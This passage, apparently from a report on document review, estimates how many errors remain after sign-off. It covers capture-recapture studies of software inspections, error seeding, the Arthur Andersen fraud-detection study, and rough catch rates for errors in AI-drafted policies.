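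Even when there are many errors, the method usually underestimates the total, because both reviewers tend to find the easy ones. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, each reviewer finds 35 on average, including 18.5 that the other also finds. The formula gives 35 × 35 ÷ 18.5, or about 66 errors, when there are 100. By that estimate, about 15 errors remain after both reviews, but on average 48.5 do. If the reviewers discuss the draft, their findings overlap more, which also lowers the estimate. The estimate would tend to be too high only if the reviewers had quite different strengths.

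*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested the method on requirements documents with known defects. One described a cash machine and had 29 defects in 17 pages. Software professionals at NASA had read the documents, each working alone, and the researchers treated every possible group of two to six readers as a separate inspection. They compared the simple approach with models that allow for differences between defects or between readers.

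Most estimates were too low. With fewer than four readers, no model was accurate enough to use. Even the better model for three readers had a typical error of more than 27%. With four or five readers, the best models allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and their typical error was 5–16%.

Those percentages apply to the total number of defects, so the percentage error in the number remaining can be much larger. If a document has 30 defects and the readers find 24, an estimate of 27 total defects is only 10% too low, but it puts the number remaining at three instead of six.

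Researchers have tried to correct for this bias. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved their estimates by grouping the errors and using experience from earlier inspections. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) adjusted its estimates by how far off estimates had been in other inspections, and found that this approach had limits in theory and in the data. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that most evaluations favoured a model that allows some errors to be harder to find than others, but that people had too little experience of using it in practice.

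Another method, which needs only one reviewer, is to plant errors in the draft. If the reviewer catches 3 of 10 planted errors and 6 real ones, her catch rate is about 30% and the draft probably had about 20 real errors. Briand and colleagues cite an argument by Musa and colleagues that planted software errors are much easier to find than real ones. If so, this estimate would also be too low.

An organisation with one or two signatories should treat a capture-recapture estimate as a rough minimum. Many other errors probably remain if two reviewers find largely different ones. If they find the same ones, the draft may be nearly clean or may contain many errors that neither can detect.

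### Corporate fraud after the fall of Arthur Andersen

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much misconduct normally stays hidden in signed company accounts. It uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed US companies, including the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors betting on falling share prices examined these companies unusually closely.

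Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their estimate needs two assumptions:

- Andersen's clients had committed misconduct as often as other companies.
- The extra scrutiny exposed all the misconduct at Andersen's former clients.

Under those assumptions, the rate exposed at former Andersen clients is the true rate, so:

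share normally detected = rate exposed at other companies ÷ rate exposed at former Andersen clients

Dyck and colleagues' results imply that the rate of corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors, was about 14% at former Andersen clients and 5% at other companies, so about a third of the misreporting normally came to light. That share was 29% for frauds detected by auditors (based on only 21 cases), 47% for securities fraud in general, and 52% for misconduct that led to enforcement by the US financial regulator. Their best estimate, which combines the first two measures, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–45%.

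The first assumption looks reasonable. Andersen's clients were no worse than other companies on eight measures of actual or likely misconduct from 1998 to 2000. The two groups again had similar rates from 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded.

The second assumption is probably false, because even close scrutiny misses some fraud. Other companies may also have faced more scrutiny than usual after Enron. Either problem would put the true share detected below a third, so Dyck and colleagues treat their figure as an upper limit. However, new auditors who wanted to distance themselves from Andersen may have demanded corrections that others would have considered unnecessary, which would make the estimate too low.

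The third covers misconduct found by anyone, including regulators and journalists, often years after the accounts were signed, so it is not a catch rate for sign-off. People also try to hide fraud, while nobody is hiding an AI system's mistakes. The study is more useful here as a warning that most errors in signed documents may never be found, even when the documents are important and widely read.

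Organisations can audit their signed documents without waiting for a scandal. A hospital could choose 100 signed policies at random and have specialists check every statement in them. If the specialists find errors in 12 policies, and ordinary use had revealed errors in only 4 of those, then at most a third of the faulty policies normally come to light.

### Plausible catch rates by kind of error

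The ranges below are rough judgements for one knowledgeable person who reviews a draft in the ordinary way. They are not confidence intervals.

| Kind of error | Plausible catch rate | Main evidence | How far the evidence must stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable citations that are fabricated | 10–30% | Authors and journals removed about 15% of fabricated references from biology preprints | Far for filings, since lawyers have more reason to look up sources. Less far for policies. Few specifications depend on citations. |
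| Internal contradictions | 30–50% | 32% of peer reviewers noticed that a paper's results did not support its conclusions. Teams found 35% of all errors in a railway specification, and auditors somewhat under half of those in audit files. | A short way for specifications, further for policies and filings |
| Wrong substance | 25–50% | BMJ reviewers caught 29–33%, physicians with AI-drafted replies 25–35%, and physicians signing dictated notes 49% | Moderately for policies in the signatory's own field. Far for filings, which require reading the sources, and for specifications with no source to compare. |
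| Omissions | 10–35% | Ordinary peer review caught or removed 17–19% of inadequate items in trial reports. Physicians caught 25–35% of the errors in AI-drafted replies, including omissions. | Far for all three, especially where no standard list of contents exists |

The range for citations is the least certain because the catch rate depends almost entirely on how many the reviewer looks up. A reviewer who looks up all of them should catch more than 90% of the errors. The catch rate for omissions can also be well outside its range, as when reviewers using the COBPeer form caught 84%.

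For contradictions and wrong substance, the upper end is more plausible if the signatory knows the subject well and has no other task. Doctors with no other task caught about 66%, and audit specialists up to 75%. The lower end is more plausible if the document is long, or if the signatory is tired or doesn't know the subject well.

Suppose that an AI-drafted policy contains ten errors, of which two are fabricated citations, two are contradictions, four are wrong statements and two are omissions. (These numbers are invented.) With the ranges in the table, the number remaining after sign-off would average:

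| Kind of error | In the draft | After ordinary sign-off | If someone also looks up every citation and completes a form for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 2 | 1.4–1.8 | 0.1 |
| Contradictions | 2 | 1.0–1.4 | 1.0–1.4 |
| Wrong statements | 4 | 2.0–3.0 | 2.0–3.0 |
| Omissions | 2 | 1.3–1.8 | 0.4 |
| Total | 10 | 5.7–8.0 | 3.5–4.9 |

The last column uses assumed catch rates of 95% for citations and 80% for omissions. The form could reach 80% for omissions only if its questions covered the missing material, which is more likely for a routine drug policy than for the specification of a new system.
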